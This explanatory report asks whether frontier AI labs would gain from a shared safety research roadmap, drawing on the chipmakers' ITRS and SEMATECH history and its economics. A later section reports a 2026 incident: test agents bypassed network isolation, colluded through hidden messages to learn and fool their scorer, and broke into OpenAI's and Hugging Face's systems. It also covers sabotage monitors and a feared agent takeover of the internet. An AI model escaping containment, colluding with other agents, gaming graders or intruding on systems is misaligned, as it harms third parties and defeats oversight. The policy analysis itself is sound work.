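# Whether frontier AI developers have incentives to join a shared safety research roadmap

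## What a shared research roadmap is

A research roadmap is a published, regularly revised plan that lists the technical problems a field must solve, with targets and dates. Following it is voluntary. Rival chipmakers wrote such plans together from 1992 to 2016. The question is whether frontier AI developers, or "labs" (the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), have similar reasons to plan their safety research together, and what each would gain or lose by joining.

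Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as their makers intend, on detecting when they do not, and on limiting misuse. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. Much of the difficulty of sharing a safety roadmap comes from the overlap between the two.

### The semiconductor roadmap

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, began the series with a three-day workshop in Irving, Texas, in November 1992. Gordon Moore of Intel chaired it, and about 200 people from companies, universities and government attended. Spencer and Seidel describe the workshop in *International Technology Roadmaps*. Theirs is an insiders' account, since both men belonged to SEMATECH, the chipmakers' research consortium, which helped to organise it. Eleven working groups each took one part of chipmaking, such as packaging or lithography, the printing of circuit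 patterns onto silicon. The organisers sent round a draft beforehand. The groups met separately, then jointly, then separately again, until they agreed or took the dispute to the full meeting. They needed the joint sessions because one group's decisions affected another's work. For example, finer patterns from lithography meant that the interconnect group had to plan for finer wiring.

The resulting roadmap was mostly tables. The 1992 tables covered the fifteen years to 2007 and projected that the smallest feature on a chip would shrink from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.25 in 1998 and 0.10 in 2007. The planners also aimed to cut the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon from $4.00 to $3.50 over the period, and allowed lithography 35 percent of the budget. Spencer and Seidel estimated that the whole exercise cost roughly $1 million a year.

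More American editions followed in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 the trade associations of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in an update, and a year later the five regions published the first full *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, or ITRS. After that they rewrote it in odd years and corrected the tables in even ones. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2009) had sixteen working groups. Eleven followed a chip from design to packaging, and five covered shared concerns such as measurement and environmental safety. Their members included chipmakers, equipment and materials suppliers, academics and government researchers. Suppliers were heavily represented in lithography, where the needs were near-term, while researchers made up a larger share of the group on devices that were still experimental.

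A typical row of the 2009 tables gives the half-pitch of a memory chip, which is half the distance from one metal line to the next, as 52 nanometres for 2009, 36 for 2012, 22.5 for 2016 and 8.9 for 2024. Each number was coloured to show whether manufacturers knew how to achieve it. White meant that they already had a workable solution and were refining it. Yellow meant that they knew the solution but had more development to do. Red meant that nobody knew how to manufacture it, and a separate mark meant that a stopgap would do for the start of production. Engineers called the red region the "Red Brick Wall". Kahng (2002), in slides on the roadmap, also defined a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars in research and development.

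The colours were more useful than the numbers, as one case shows. Kyu, in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, followed the target for the area of a single memory cell through successive editions. In 2001 the target was 0.135 square micrometres, with yellow starting two years out and red in 2013, when the cell would have to shrink to 0.0041. So researchers had twelve years' notice that shrinking the existing design would not be enough. By 2007 they had a solution, a radical change to the structure of the transistor, and by 2013 the industry had overcome the obstacle. Kyu also records the misses. The planners slowed the targets in 2003 and 2005, sped them up in 2007 and 2009, and then had to slow them again. A success chosen in hindsight can't prove that the roadmap caused the breakthrough, and Kyu notes that there has been little research on how the roadmaps affected the industry.

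The ITRS stated in 2009 that taking part committed no company to the targets, and that nobody should use them as a basis for legal claims. Red numbers were warnings, not targets. Kyu adds that the roadmaps contained no funding programmes, plans for carrying out the research or market analysis, and that as a matter of policy they named no preferred solution. Only part of the research was to be shared. Under the 1994 edition, companies were to pay for their own development of the next two generations of chips, the whole research community would share work on the two after that, and universities, government laboratories and consortia would lead on anything further off. The targets still had some force because, as the ITRS admitted, companies measured one another against them.

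The roadmaps were also meant for readers beyond the members. *Semiconductor Technology Roadmap Committee of Japan*, a page from the Japanese electronics trade body JEITA, lists makers of manufacturing and measuring equipment, materials firms, universities and research consortia among the committee's intended readers. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* (2022) credits the ITRS above all as a guide for equipment and materials companies. The series ended with an edition published in 2016, and the engineers' association IEEE took over with a successor that started from applications. *New Roadmap for Microelectronics* (2025) attributes "years of disjointed efforts" to the loss of the ITRS, though that paper was introducing a replacement plan, which created an incentive to see the gap as large.

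### Four things that are not roadmaps

When people talk about AI companies "working together on safety", they may mean any of several arrangements with very different obligations for members.

Members of a jointly funded laboratory have to contribute money and usually staff. The AI version is the "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Brundage argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries. A roadmap, by comparison, costs a few salaries and some travel, and its members can keep doing all their research in-house.

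A shared research roadmap is mostly about methods that don't exist yet, which is why the chipmakers could make theirs non-binding. A standard has to rest on existing methods, because the members of a standards body agree on what a company must do and someone then checks that it complies. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies have been planning a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a version with federal oversight, modelled on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.

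Under an agreement to exchange threat information, labs disclose specific, recent events. If one lab finds a way past its model's safeguards, or catches criminals using the model, it tells the others quickly and in confidence. The lab can do this without revealing where it thinks its technology is going.

An agreement to slow down requires restraint, which is the hardest of the four for a company in a race to give. *Coordinated Pausing* describes one design, in which all developers stop certain work whenever any of them discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model, and resume only after analysing the danger and putting precautions in place. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies on September 12, 2026 to slow the improvement of their most advanced models, and Hindustan Times quotes both Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman in support. Under a roadmap, by contrast,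 every lab could still train whatever models it liked.

Participants in a shared roadmap disclose expert opinion on which problems are hard, how much progress anyone has made on them, and when the answers will be due.

### Proposals for AI

The idea of a roadmap for AI safety is about ten years old. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the Czech company GoodAI, proposed an independent AI Roadmap Institute that would convert the published roadmaps of different research groups into a common form, compare them and track the field's progress. GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* page divides roadmaps into two kinds, those on how to build general AI and those on how to keep humanity safe during and after its arrival. The institute was meant to study existing roadmaps, not to bring competitors together to write a shared one.

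The *Research Roadmap* from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, lists research goals for putting safety into practice in machine-learning systems generally, including those used in medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. It is the centre's own agenda rather than an agreement among competitors.

The proposal closest in spirit is the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*. It would confine the riskiest training runs to secure, government-owned data centres, where companies would do their own work under official oversight and follow a "shared roadmap for creating and testing the most powerful AI models". That roadmap would cover capability research as well as safety, and companies would take part because the government allowed such work nowhere else. It is hard to find a proposal to copy the chipmakers' format for AI safety, with rival labs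 volunteering to fill in dated targets and mark the unsolved ones red.

### An invented entry

No such document exists, so everything in the middle column of the example below is invented, including the numbers. The entry is about a monitor, a second system that reads what an AI agent does and raises an alarm.

| Field | Invented entry | What a lab reveals by helping to fill it in |
|---|---|---|
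| Problem | Detect sabotage that an AI agent hides in the software it writes | That its staff take this failure seriously, perhaps because they have seen it in their own models |
| Capability by which a solution is needed | Agents that finish, without supervision, a project that takes a skilled engineer one month; expected in 18 months | When it expects its own models to reach that level |
| Measurable target | The monitor catches 99 of 100 planted acts of sabotage, raises a false alarm on at most 1 honest change in 1,000, and adds at most 5 percent to running costs | How much risk it would accept in a product, and how much it would pay to lower it |
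| Present state | Red: the best monitor catches 82 of 100, and nobody knows how to close the gap | How well its own defences work, which interests customers and attackers alike |
| Groups able to work on it | Three labs, one government institute, two university teams | Where it has expertise, where it has none, and which outside groups it relies on |

The AI entry differs most from its model in the second row. Chipmakers could label their columns with years because the whole industry already knew the pace. As Kyu explains, once the planners assumed that chips would go on shrinking at the usual rate, a simple formula gave the dimensions for every later generation. An engineer who wrote "0.18 micrometres, 2001" in a table revealed nothing about an employer's plans. AI has no agreed schedule like this. The need for a safety method depends on what models can do, so the natural column heading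 is a level of capability, and somebody then has to guess when models will reach it. The best-informed guesses come from people who have seen unreleased models. If a lab's representative argues for six months when everyone else has said eighteen, the others learn something about that lab's progress.

The present-state row creates a similar problem with attackers and competitors. A lab that reports a poor figure shows attackers where it is weak and gives a competitor's sales staff an argument against it. A very good figure invites questions about how the lab achieved it. The target row also raises a legal worry, because a number that a company helped to choose could be used against it in a lawsuit after an accident. The ITRS ruled out the use of its targets in commercial disputes, evidently because of a similar concern, though a disclaimer doesn't bind a court.

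Publishing only the group's consensus, as the semiconductor roadmap did, would reduce some of this exposure. With 200 people at the semiconductor workshop, an outsider had little chance of tracing a number to one firm. A consensus among four or five labs would hide much less from outsiders and nothing from the other participants. Filling in the problem row would probably reveal the least, since labs already publish papers about many of the failures they worry about.

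### Four terms from economics

The arguments over whether a lab should join lean on a few ideas that economists use for research in general.

A *public good* is something that many can use at once without using it up, and that is hard to withhold from people who haven't paid for it. A published test for hidden sabotage is a public good because fifty labs can run it at the same time, and its sponsors can't keep others from using it once it is online. The 1992 roadmap was one too. Spencer and Seidel note that the American chipmakers gave the reports away worldwide, so even a foreign competitor that had not taken part could read them.

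*Free-riding* is benefiting from work that others pay for. Suppose such a test costs $10 million to build and is worth $6 million to each of three labs. Its total value is $18 million, but a lab that built it alone would lose $4 million. If all three split the cost equally, each gains about $2.7 million. If only two split it, they still gain $1 million each, but the third gains the full $6 million, so each lab would prefer that the other two pay for the test.

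*Spillover* is the share of the total benefit from one firm's research that its rivals get without paying. If a lab invents a cheaper monitor that saves it $12 million, and competitors who read its paper save a combined $8 million, the total benefit is $20 million and the spillover is 40 percent. The inventor may or may not object, depending on how its competitors use their savings.

*Precompetitive research* produces results that rivals all need and do not expect to compete on. The foreword to the 1994 roadmap used the word "precompetitive" in its appeal for more cooperation. Kyu reproduces a good example from the roadmaps: researchers could develop one stage for lithography machines that would work with several light sources, so that the backers of each source need not build their own. It is harder to tell which safety research is precompetitive. A test for sabotage looks precompetitive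 to a lab that regards it as a chore, but much less so to a lab that sells its models to banks by promoting their reliability.

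## Why chipmakers joined one

In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Gordon Moore recalled that American chipmakers were very independent and wanted the government as a customer but otherwise preferred it to stay away. By 1992, these companies were writing a common research plan for four reasons: they were losing to Japanese firms, they were all paying to solve the same problems, toolmakers needed evidence of demand before building new machines, and each new generation of chips needed many machines and materials to be ready at once.

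### Japanese competition

Japan replaced the United States as the world's leading chip producer in 1985, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors. Moore thought American firms were still good at developing new devices but poor at manufacturing them. American plants got 80 to 90 percent of wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, to the end of the production line, compared with 98 percent in Japan. With the same equipment, Japanese plants produced two to three times as many wafers in a given time. The world's nine largest makers of chipmaking equipment were all American in 1980, but by 1990 four of the top five were Japanese, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991).

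Japanese competition reduced what an American chipmaker stood to lose by helping another. As long as Intel and Motorola mainly took sales from each other, any Intel research that helped Motorola hurt Intel. If Motorola's extra sales came mostly from Japanese firms, Intel lost much less by sharing its research, and both companies gained if the American toolmakers they relied on survived.

In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the chipmakers' decline might threaten national security, and the Defense Department agreed to pay about half the cost of a joint research consortium. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced Moore at the National Research Council's symposium, doubted that the consortium would have formed without the government's involvement, which he thought made most of the companies feel they had to join.

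Japanese competition was not always enough to make American companies cooperate. U.S. Memories, a planned joint venture to manufacture memory chips in America, collapsed in early 1990. Its chairman, Wilfred Corrigan, told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that Japanese producers had announced price cuts and factory expansions to pressure their American customers not to join. U.S. Memories would have had to compete with those prices. SEMATECH, the research consortium, would not, because its charter barred it from making chips for sale (Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, 1989).

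### Sharing the cost of common problems

Fourteen companies founded that consortium, SEMATECH, in August 1987, after a 1984 law had reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. Its annual budget was about $200 million. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent staff for 6 to 30 months, and these made up about 220 of the 400 technical employees in Austin, Texas. Only American-owned firms could join. SEMATECH turned down a Japanese applicant in 1988. *High-tech R&D subsidies* identifies the applicant as Hitachi's American subsidiary, while *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) identifies it as NEC.

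A company that paid the maximum covered 7.5 percent of the budget and could use all of the results. The benefit depended on how much of the work it would otherwise have done alone, and members were slow to learn how much that was. William Spencer, SEMATECH's second chief executive, recalled in the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* that one engineer's employer told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet". According to GAO, once people started talking, many companies discovered that they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar faults. Moore thought that this made the members' internal research more efficient, with less duplication and fewer dead ends.

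The consortium first planned to spend more than 80 percent of its money in-house, mostly on a model factory, but the plan went badly. Some members expected next-generation technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. The staff then learned that they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume, which was hard without selling chips.

In 1989 an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. At that rate the suppliers might not survive, so SEMATECH began paying them to improve their machines. Irwin and Klenow report that spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years, more than half of the 1991 budget. Intel told a trade magazine that better yields and efficiency had saved it $200 million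 to $300 million, in return for contributions of about $17 million a year.

SEMATECH and the roadmap were separate, so evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other. But they were closely linked, and Spencer and Seidel write that by 1995 SEMATECH was arranging its own research programmes under the roadmap's headings.

### The toolmaker's risk

A toolmaker has to spend years and large sums developing a new machine before any chipmaker orders one. In the 1980s many American toolmakers were small firms with a single product, and Moore observed that such a company often lasted only about as long as its machine was needed. Bill Martin, who had worked at the chipmakers Mostek and VLSI Technology, recalled on the trade site 3D InCites that before 1992 each supplier asked its own customers what they wanted and planned from their answers. Those answers could easily differ, and nobody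 was responsible for reconciling them.

A common plan could settle questions as far-reaching as wafer size, where a new diameter requires new versions of nearly every machine in the factory. The 1992 roadmap listed the wafer size for 2001 as "200-400" millimetres, a range too wide to design a machine around. The 1994 edition set it at 300 millimetres for the generations due in 2001 and 2004.

An invented example shows the effect on a supplier's decision. A tool costs $300 million to develop and $7 million to build, and sells for $15 million, so each sale contributes $8 million towards the development cost. Three chipmakers might buy it. Each will buy 20 if the tool is ready for that chipmaker's next generation of chips, and will otherwise buy something else. If the chipmakers keep their dates to themselves, the toolmaker has to guess, with a 50 percent chance of being right about each one.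 If they publish a common date, the chance rises to 80 percent, but not to 100, because any of them may still change its mind.

| | Dates private | Common date published |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given chipmaker buys | 50% | 80% |
| Expected number of tools sold | 30 | 48 |
| Expected sales | $450 million | $720 million |
| Expected margin on those sales | $240 million | $384 million |
| Expected profit after development | −$60 million | +$84 million |
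| Chance of losing money | 50% | about 10% |

If the chipmakers keep their dates private, the toolmaker shouldn't build the machine, even though it would make $180 million if all three bought one. The project breaks even when each sale has a 62.5 percent chance, so a published date doesn't need to be very reliable to change the decision.

The chipmakers benefit because the machine exists. Any one of them could have got it built by covering the $60 million shortfall, but then its rivals could have bought the same machine without contributing. SEMATECH first dealt with this problem by barring toolmakers, for a year, from selling non-members any equipment developed with its help. Toolmakers and non-members objected fiercely, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991, keeping only members' right to buy six to nine months before everyone else. A published date has no such drawback for the supplier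 because it enlarges the market, and the chipmakers give up very little for it.

It also creates a new danger that all the customers will be late together. Because the date commits nobody, the supplier bears the loss if it slips. In the example, the toolmaker is again better off not building if there is more than about a 22 percent chance that all three customers postpone and buy nothing. Something like this happened with 300-millimetre wafers. Moore acknowledged complaints from suppliers that SEMATECH had started the move too early, because they had invested in the new equipment before chipmakers were willing to accept the new size. In *Consortium Mania Sweeps 450mm Landscape*, LaPedus partly blames the planning, because SEMATECH and a Japanese-led group left the equipment industry out of running the development effort.

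### Parts that have to arrive together

A toolmaker that guesses its customers' dates correctly can still fail because another supplier is late. In lithography, a machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. Instruments then measure whether the lines are the right width. Finer lines generally need light of a shorter wavelength. Michael Polcari of IBM explained at the same symposium as Moore that the light source, lenses, mask and resist all depend on that wavelength, so changing it can mean changing the whole system.

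If the exposure machine, the mask, the resist and the measuring instruments each have a 90 percent chance of being ready in the planned year, the chance that all four are ready is only about 66 percent. Guaranteeing that one will be ready raises that chance to only 73 percent, so a company that spends heavily to perfect the exposure machine gets a poor return unless the other three also improve.

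SEMATECH was already planning the parts of lithography together in 1987. Its lithography workshop listed the possible exposure technologies for chips with 0.35-micrometre features and considered what each would need in masks, resist and measurement. The planners listed X-rays as an option and did not foresee that an existing optical method could be extended to that size. Planning the parts together kept the options open but did not show which one the industry would choose, and it settled on the optical method only in 1994.

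Looking at the whole system also exposed gaps that no single company had a reason to fill. The 1992 roadmap concluded that the industry was investing too unevenly across production, design, testing and packaging, and the following year SEMATECH's board ordered new work on the neglected areas. Flamm's *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009) describes this as a main purpose of the exercise. The participants agreed when each technology had to be ready, then put more research into the likely "showstoppers".

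### What membership did to research spending

If SEMATECH saved its members from repeating one another's work, their research budgets should have fallen. Irwin and Klenow tested this with the published accounts of 71 American semiconductor firms from 1970 to 1993. They compared research spending as a share of sales at member and non-member firms, controlling for each firm's usual level, its spending the year before, its age, and industry conditions each year.

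Before adjustment, members' research spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales after 1988, while non-members' rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. After the adjustments, membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. Irwin and Klenow took 1.4 points as typical, which equals about $300 million a year on members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, or 9 percent of all research spending in the sample.

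Irwin and Klenow compared two explanations for why chipmakers joined SEMATECH. Members might have joined to commit one another to research with large spillovers, which each would otherwise have left to the others. In that case, their total research spending should have risen, by at most 1 percent of sales. Or they might have joined to stop duplicating work, in which case their spending should have fallen. It fell, and Irwin and Klenow concluded that this supported the second explanation, and that companies that save money by cooperating don't need a subsidy to do it.

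Their model also gives a rough estimate of how much members gained. With 14 equal members and a government match, each dollar of dues bought $28 of research. Let θ be the value to a member of a dollar of SEMATECH's research, relative to a dollar of its own research. Since dues were 1 percent of sales, a member could cut its total research spending by (28θ − 1) percent of sales and still know just as much. A fall of 1.4 percent of sales implies that θ was about 0.09. Membership could therefore save a company money even if each dollar of the consortium's research was worth only nine cents to it, because the other members and the government paid for most of the research. Without the government's half, the same θ leaves a saving of only 0.2 percent of sales, and a company that found the research less useful than average could lose money by staying.

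These numbers are fragile. The sample included only 6 of the 14 members. It left out IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Hewlett-Packard because it was limited to firms whose principal business was semiconductors. The method also can't detect SEMATECH's effects on non-members. When Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data, they found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results in their main table, and they couldn't reproduce many of the others. One estimate, a fall of about one percentage point, shrank to almost nothing, although the version that gave more weight to larger firms remained at about 1.5 points. Only 11 of the 71 firms were broad-based chipmakers like the members, and 12 weren't directly involved in making semiconductors.

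Flamm and Wang then added 46 firms and five more years of data, but the estimates remained imprecise. They thought SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. But they rejected the inference about motives, because sharing groundwork lowers its cost, which can make further projects worth starting. Cooperation may therefore raise or lower total spending, whatever the firms' reasons for cooperating.

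Flamm and Wang gave the most weight to the fact that members kept paying after federal funding ended in 1996, and paid more than they had before. Tech Monitor later put the budget at around $140 million a year, all of it private, including $20 million from Motorola. Companies that had seen the results from inside and kept paying the full price presumably thought they were getting something for it. Their continued payments are a better guide to what membership was worth than the disputed $300 million, though this evidence covers only the companies that stayed.

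### Who left, and who never joined

LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. In 1994 AT&T's chip business reportedly warned that it might leave too. Irwin and Klenow report that all three departing companies complained that they had joined to develop processes for making more advanced chips, but SEMATECH was now funding equipment companies. This shift made membership less valuable because improved equipment was soon on sale to everybody, whereas better processes would have stayed largely with the members.

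SEMATECH's membership terms had never appealed to small firms. A company with $20 million in chip sales would have paid the $1 million minimum, or 5 percent of its sales, while one with $3 billion in sales paid $15 million, or 0.5 percent. Most of the executives GAO interviewed at ten non-member chipmakers gave cost as their main reason for not joining. They generally reported little or no benefit from SEMATECH's research, although five thought it was helping the industry's competitive position at least moderately. Moore said one disappointment was that almost no new American company had joined since the founding.

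T. J. Rodgers, who ran Cypress Semiconductor, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the equipment grants were "kick-back contracts" because they paid for joint work between toolmakers and large members such as Intel. SEMATECH replied that only 4 to 5 percent of the $160 million in equipment contracts had gone back to members. In Reason's *The New Mr. Chips*, Rodgers also accused members of sending SEMATECH the employees they wanted to get rid of and deducting the salaries from their dues. The Los Angeles Times, too, reported that companies wouldn't commit their best engineers. Members of SEMATECH's technical advisory board told GAO that they rated the borrowed staff highly, but the board members came from the companies that had sent those staff.

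All of these complaints concern the SEMATECH consortium, with its dues, grants and borrowed engineers. Joining the roadmap required much less, and it attracted companies outside SEMATECH. Semiconductor Digest reported that when SEMATECH opened an international branch in 1998, five foreign chipmakers joined, but Samsung and LG Semicon declined and SEMATECH did not invite Japanese firms. The Korean and Japanese trade associations joined the roadmap that same year.

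### A schedule to beat

Chipmakers also had a reason to dislike the roadmap itself. Each company could see from the published dates when its rivals expected to have a technology, and a company that had it ready a year sooner could sell better chips until its rivals caught up. In 1994 the planners expected a new generation every three years. The 0.25-micrometre generation arrived a year early, and in 1997 the planners adopted a two-year interval for later generations.

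Under Spencer, SEMATECH explicitly aimed to cut the interval between generations from three years to two, so the faster pace wasn't simply the result of firms cheating on an agreed one. Flamm notes that competition was also intensifying around the world. Once the faster pace was established, he describes repeated calls to slow down so that companies could earn more from each generation before paying for the next. Firms didn't slow down, because any that did so alone risked losing the market to one that didn't.

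Customers benefited greatly from falling chip prices. Flamm calculates that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 40 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62 percent a year from 1995 to 1999. For memory chips, the annual fall went from 8 to 48 percent. It is hard to say how much of this the roadmap caused. To the extent that it sped up chip development, chipmakers were cutting the cost of each step while committing themselves to take steps more often, and some of their savings went to computer buyers.

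John Horrigan, whose work Flamm and Wang summarise, found evidence for the same conclusion in the stock market's reaction to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Shares in members that both made chips and built systems with them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, rose strongly, while shares in specialist chipmakers such as Intel barely moved.

### What they kept to themselves

The chipmakers could share a plan because it left out most of what they competed on. It set targets for whole classes of product, such as memory chips or microprocessors, and did not describe any company's designs. Similarly, the Advisory Council said SEMATECH's only product was general knowledge of how to make semiconductors, not of specific chips. Martin recalls that the roadmap also let suppliers decide how to design and price their own machines.

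A chipmaker's yield is the share of its chips that work, and it largely determines what each one costs to make. The planners could publish a defect target that the whole industry would have to meet, but each company kept its own yield private, along with the adjustments that had produced it, the names of its customers and the size of their orders. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *Sematech*, estimated that most production knowledge stayed within the firm that acquired it, although a significant fraction reached others. Two companies could therefore agree on the date for a 0.18-micrometre process, buy the same machines, and still earn very different profits.

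### Why the roadmap ended

The international roadmap depended on companies wanting to go in the same direction at roughly the same speed. Even in 1994 many experts doubted that chips could go on improving at the old rate. Spencer and Seidel admit that the planners assumed they would because they couldn't agree on how to model a slowdown. In early 2015 Martin wrote that the economics of circuit features below 20 nanometres were becoming prohibitive "for all but a few companies". The others were looking for different ways to improve chips, such as stacking them or packaging different kinds together, so a table of ever-smaller dimensions was little use to them.

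By 2016 only four companies (Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries) were making leading-edge logic chips, the generation sold as 14 or 16 nanometres. Suppliers therefore had less reason to want a public plan, since a toolmaker with four possible customers can ask each of them directly. Forecasts are also harder to keep anonymous in so small a group, which probably made the chipmakers warier of sharing them.

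SEMATECH was losing participants at about the same time. A notice in the Federal Register (2015) lists ten withdrawals, including the chip companies Qualcomm, Renesas and UMC, although other firms joined in the same period. The roadmap's committee tried to adapt by starting from what different products would need rather than from the next reduction in size. Martin welcomed the new version and expected to thank the committee in 2035 for its success, but the series ended the year after he wrote.

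## The case that AI labs gain by joining

People who expect AI labs to benefit from planning safety research together believe that a bad enough accident at one lab would bring losses, regulation and public distrust on all of them. Each lab would then have a selfish reason to want its rivals to be safe. Chipmakers had less reason to worry about each other's failures. If Motorola shipped a faulty chip, Intel had little to fear and might have gained some customers. Any number of AI labs can also use the same safety method at once, and they now work on many of the same problems separately.

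### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI reports that the models, which were running with reduced safeguards, bypassed the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into parts of its own research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

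Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, which were copies of the models working on separate tasks. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for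 the rest.

Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to the tests.

The attack did little economic damage, but it delayed OpenAI's own work. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, reports that the company paused its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), slowed other development and suspended work on its next model, Astra. A rival that kept training during those weeks would have gained an advantage over OpenAI. The immediate harm therefore fell mostly on the lab responsible, which counts against the claim that an accident hurts everybody.

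Politicians treated incidents at particular labs as a concern about AI in general. *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026) quotes the congressman citing escapes by both OpenAI and Anthropic models as a reason for mandatory rules for AI in general. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from the sponsors of three state laws, calls the reported behaviour "a warning shot to us all". Federal concern about one lab's models had already affected another's. Nolan reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials found similar capabilities in it.

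### Why a lab might want its rivals to be safer

Suppose four labs each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster that would cost every lab $100 billion in lost sales, new restrictions and withdrawn investment. One of them invents a monitor that halves the risk at any lab that uses it. If the inventor keeps the monitor to itself, its own expected losses fall by $500 million a year. If the other three labs also use it, the inventor's expected losses fall by $2 billion a year. The inventor therefore gains from secrecy only if sharing the monitor would help competitors take more than $1.5 billion a year in profit from it.

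Some chipmakers left SEMATECH when its work began to help their competitors as much as themselves. But an AI lab that fears accidents at rival labs wants those rivals to have its safety methods, at least up to the point where the methods also help them win business.

The result depends on how far the harm would spread. If a disaster would hurt only the lab that caused it, the inventor in the example would gain nothing from making the others safer. No AI accident has yet been large enough to show what a serious one would do to the rest of the industry, so the $100 billion figure could be far too high or far too low for the innocent labs.

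### The same problems at every lab

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that dismissing the July incident as one company's failure would be a mistake. He says similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he thinks every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* supports his claim that the problem is industry-wide, reporting that METR had documented dozens of other cases, at all the major AI companies, of agents violating their developers' or users' intentions.

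Like SEMATECH's members, AI labs may well be guarding similar secrets about similar faults. Any lab that reads the investigators' report can check whether its own agents could find an unsanctioned way to communicate, but the report came only after an attack on another company. A shared roadmap could list agent isolation as an unsolved problem before such an attack, with a test that every lab could run. It could also show labs which problems already had several teams working on them and which had none.

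Some duplication is worth keeping, because when nobody knows how to solve a problem, four teams trying different methods have a better chance than one. Like the chipmakers' roadmaps, a plan for AI safety would probably have to avoid naming a preferred solution.

### What Amodei proposed

The July incident was one of two reasons Amodei gave for wanting to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, so capabilities were improving drastically faster. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

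He called his remedy "pacing". Companies would go on training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
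3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

None of these steps is a research roadmap, although the second comes close. But Amodei's reason for now favouring a slowdown is also an argument for a roadmap. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to show the failures researchers wanted to study. Current models are capable enough to deceive and cheat, so he believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses he had in mind for the time: running operations more carefully, aligning models with human values, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them for longer. A roadmap could be organised around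 these uses, but he set no common targets or dates for them.

Amodei also wrote that if the labs slowed together, they would gain this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", because none would fall behind the others. Sam Altman of OpenAI had similarly told reporters in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's charter goes further, at least in writing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI first, and to help it instead.

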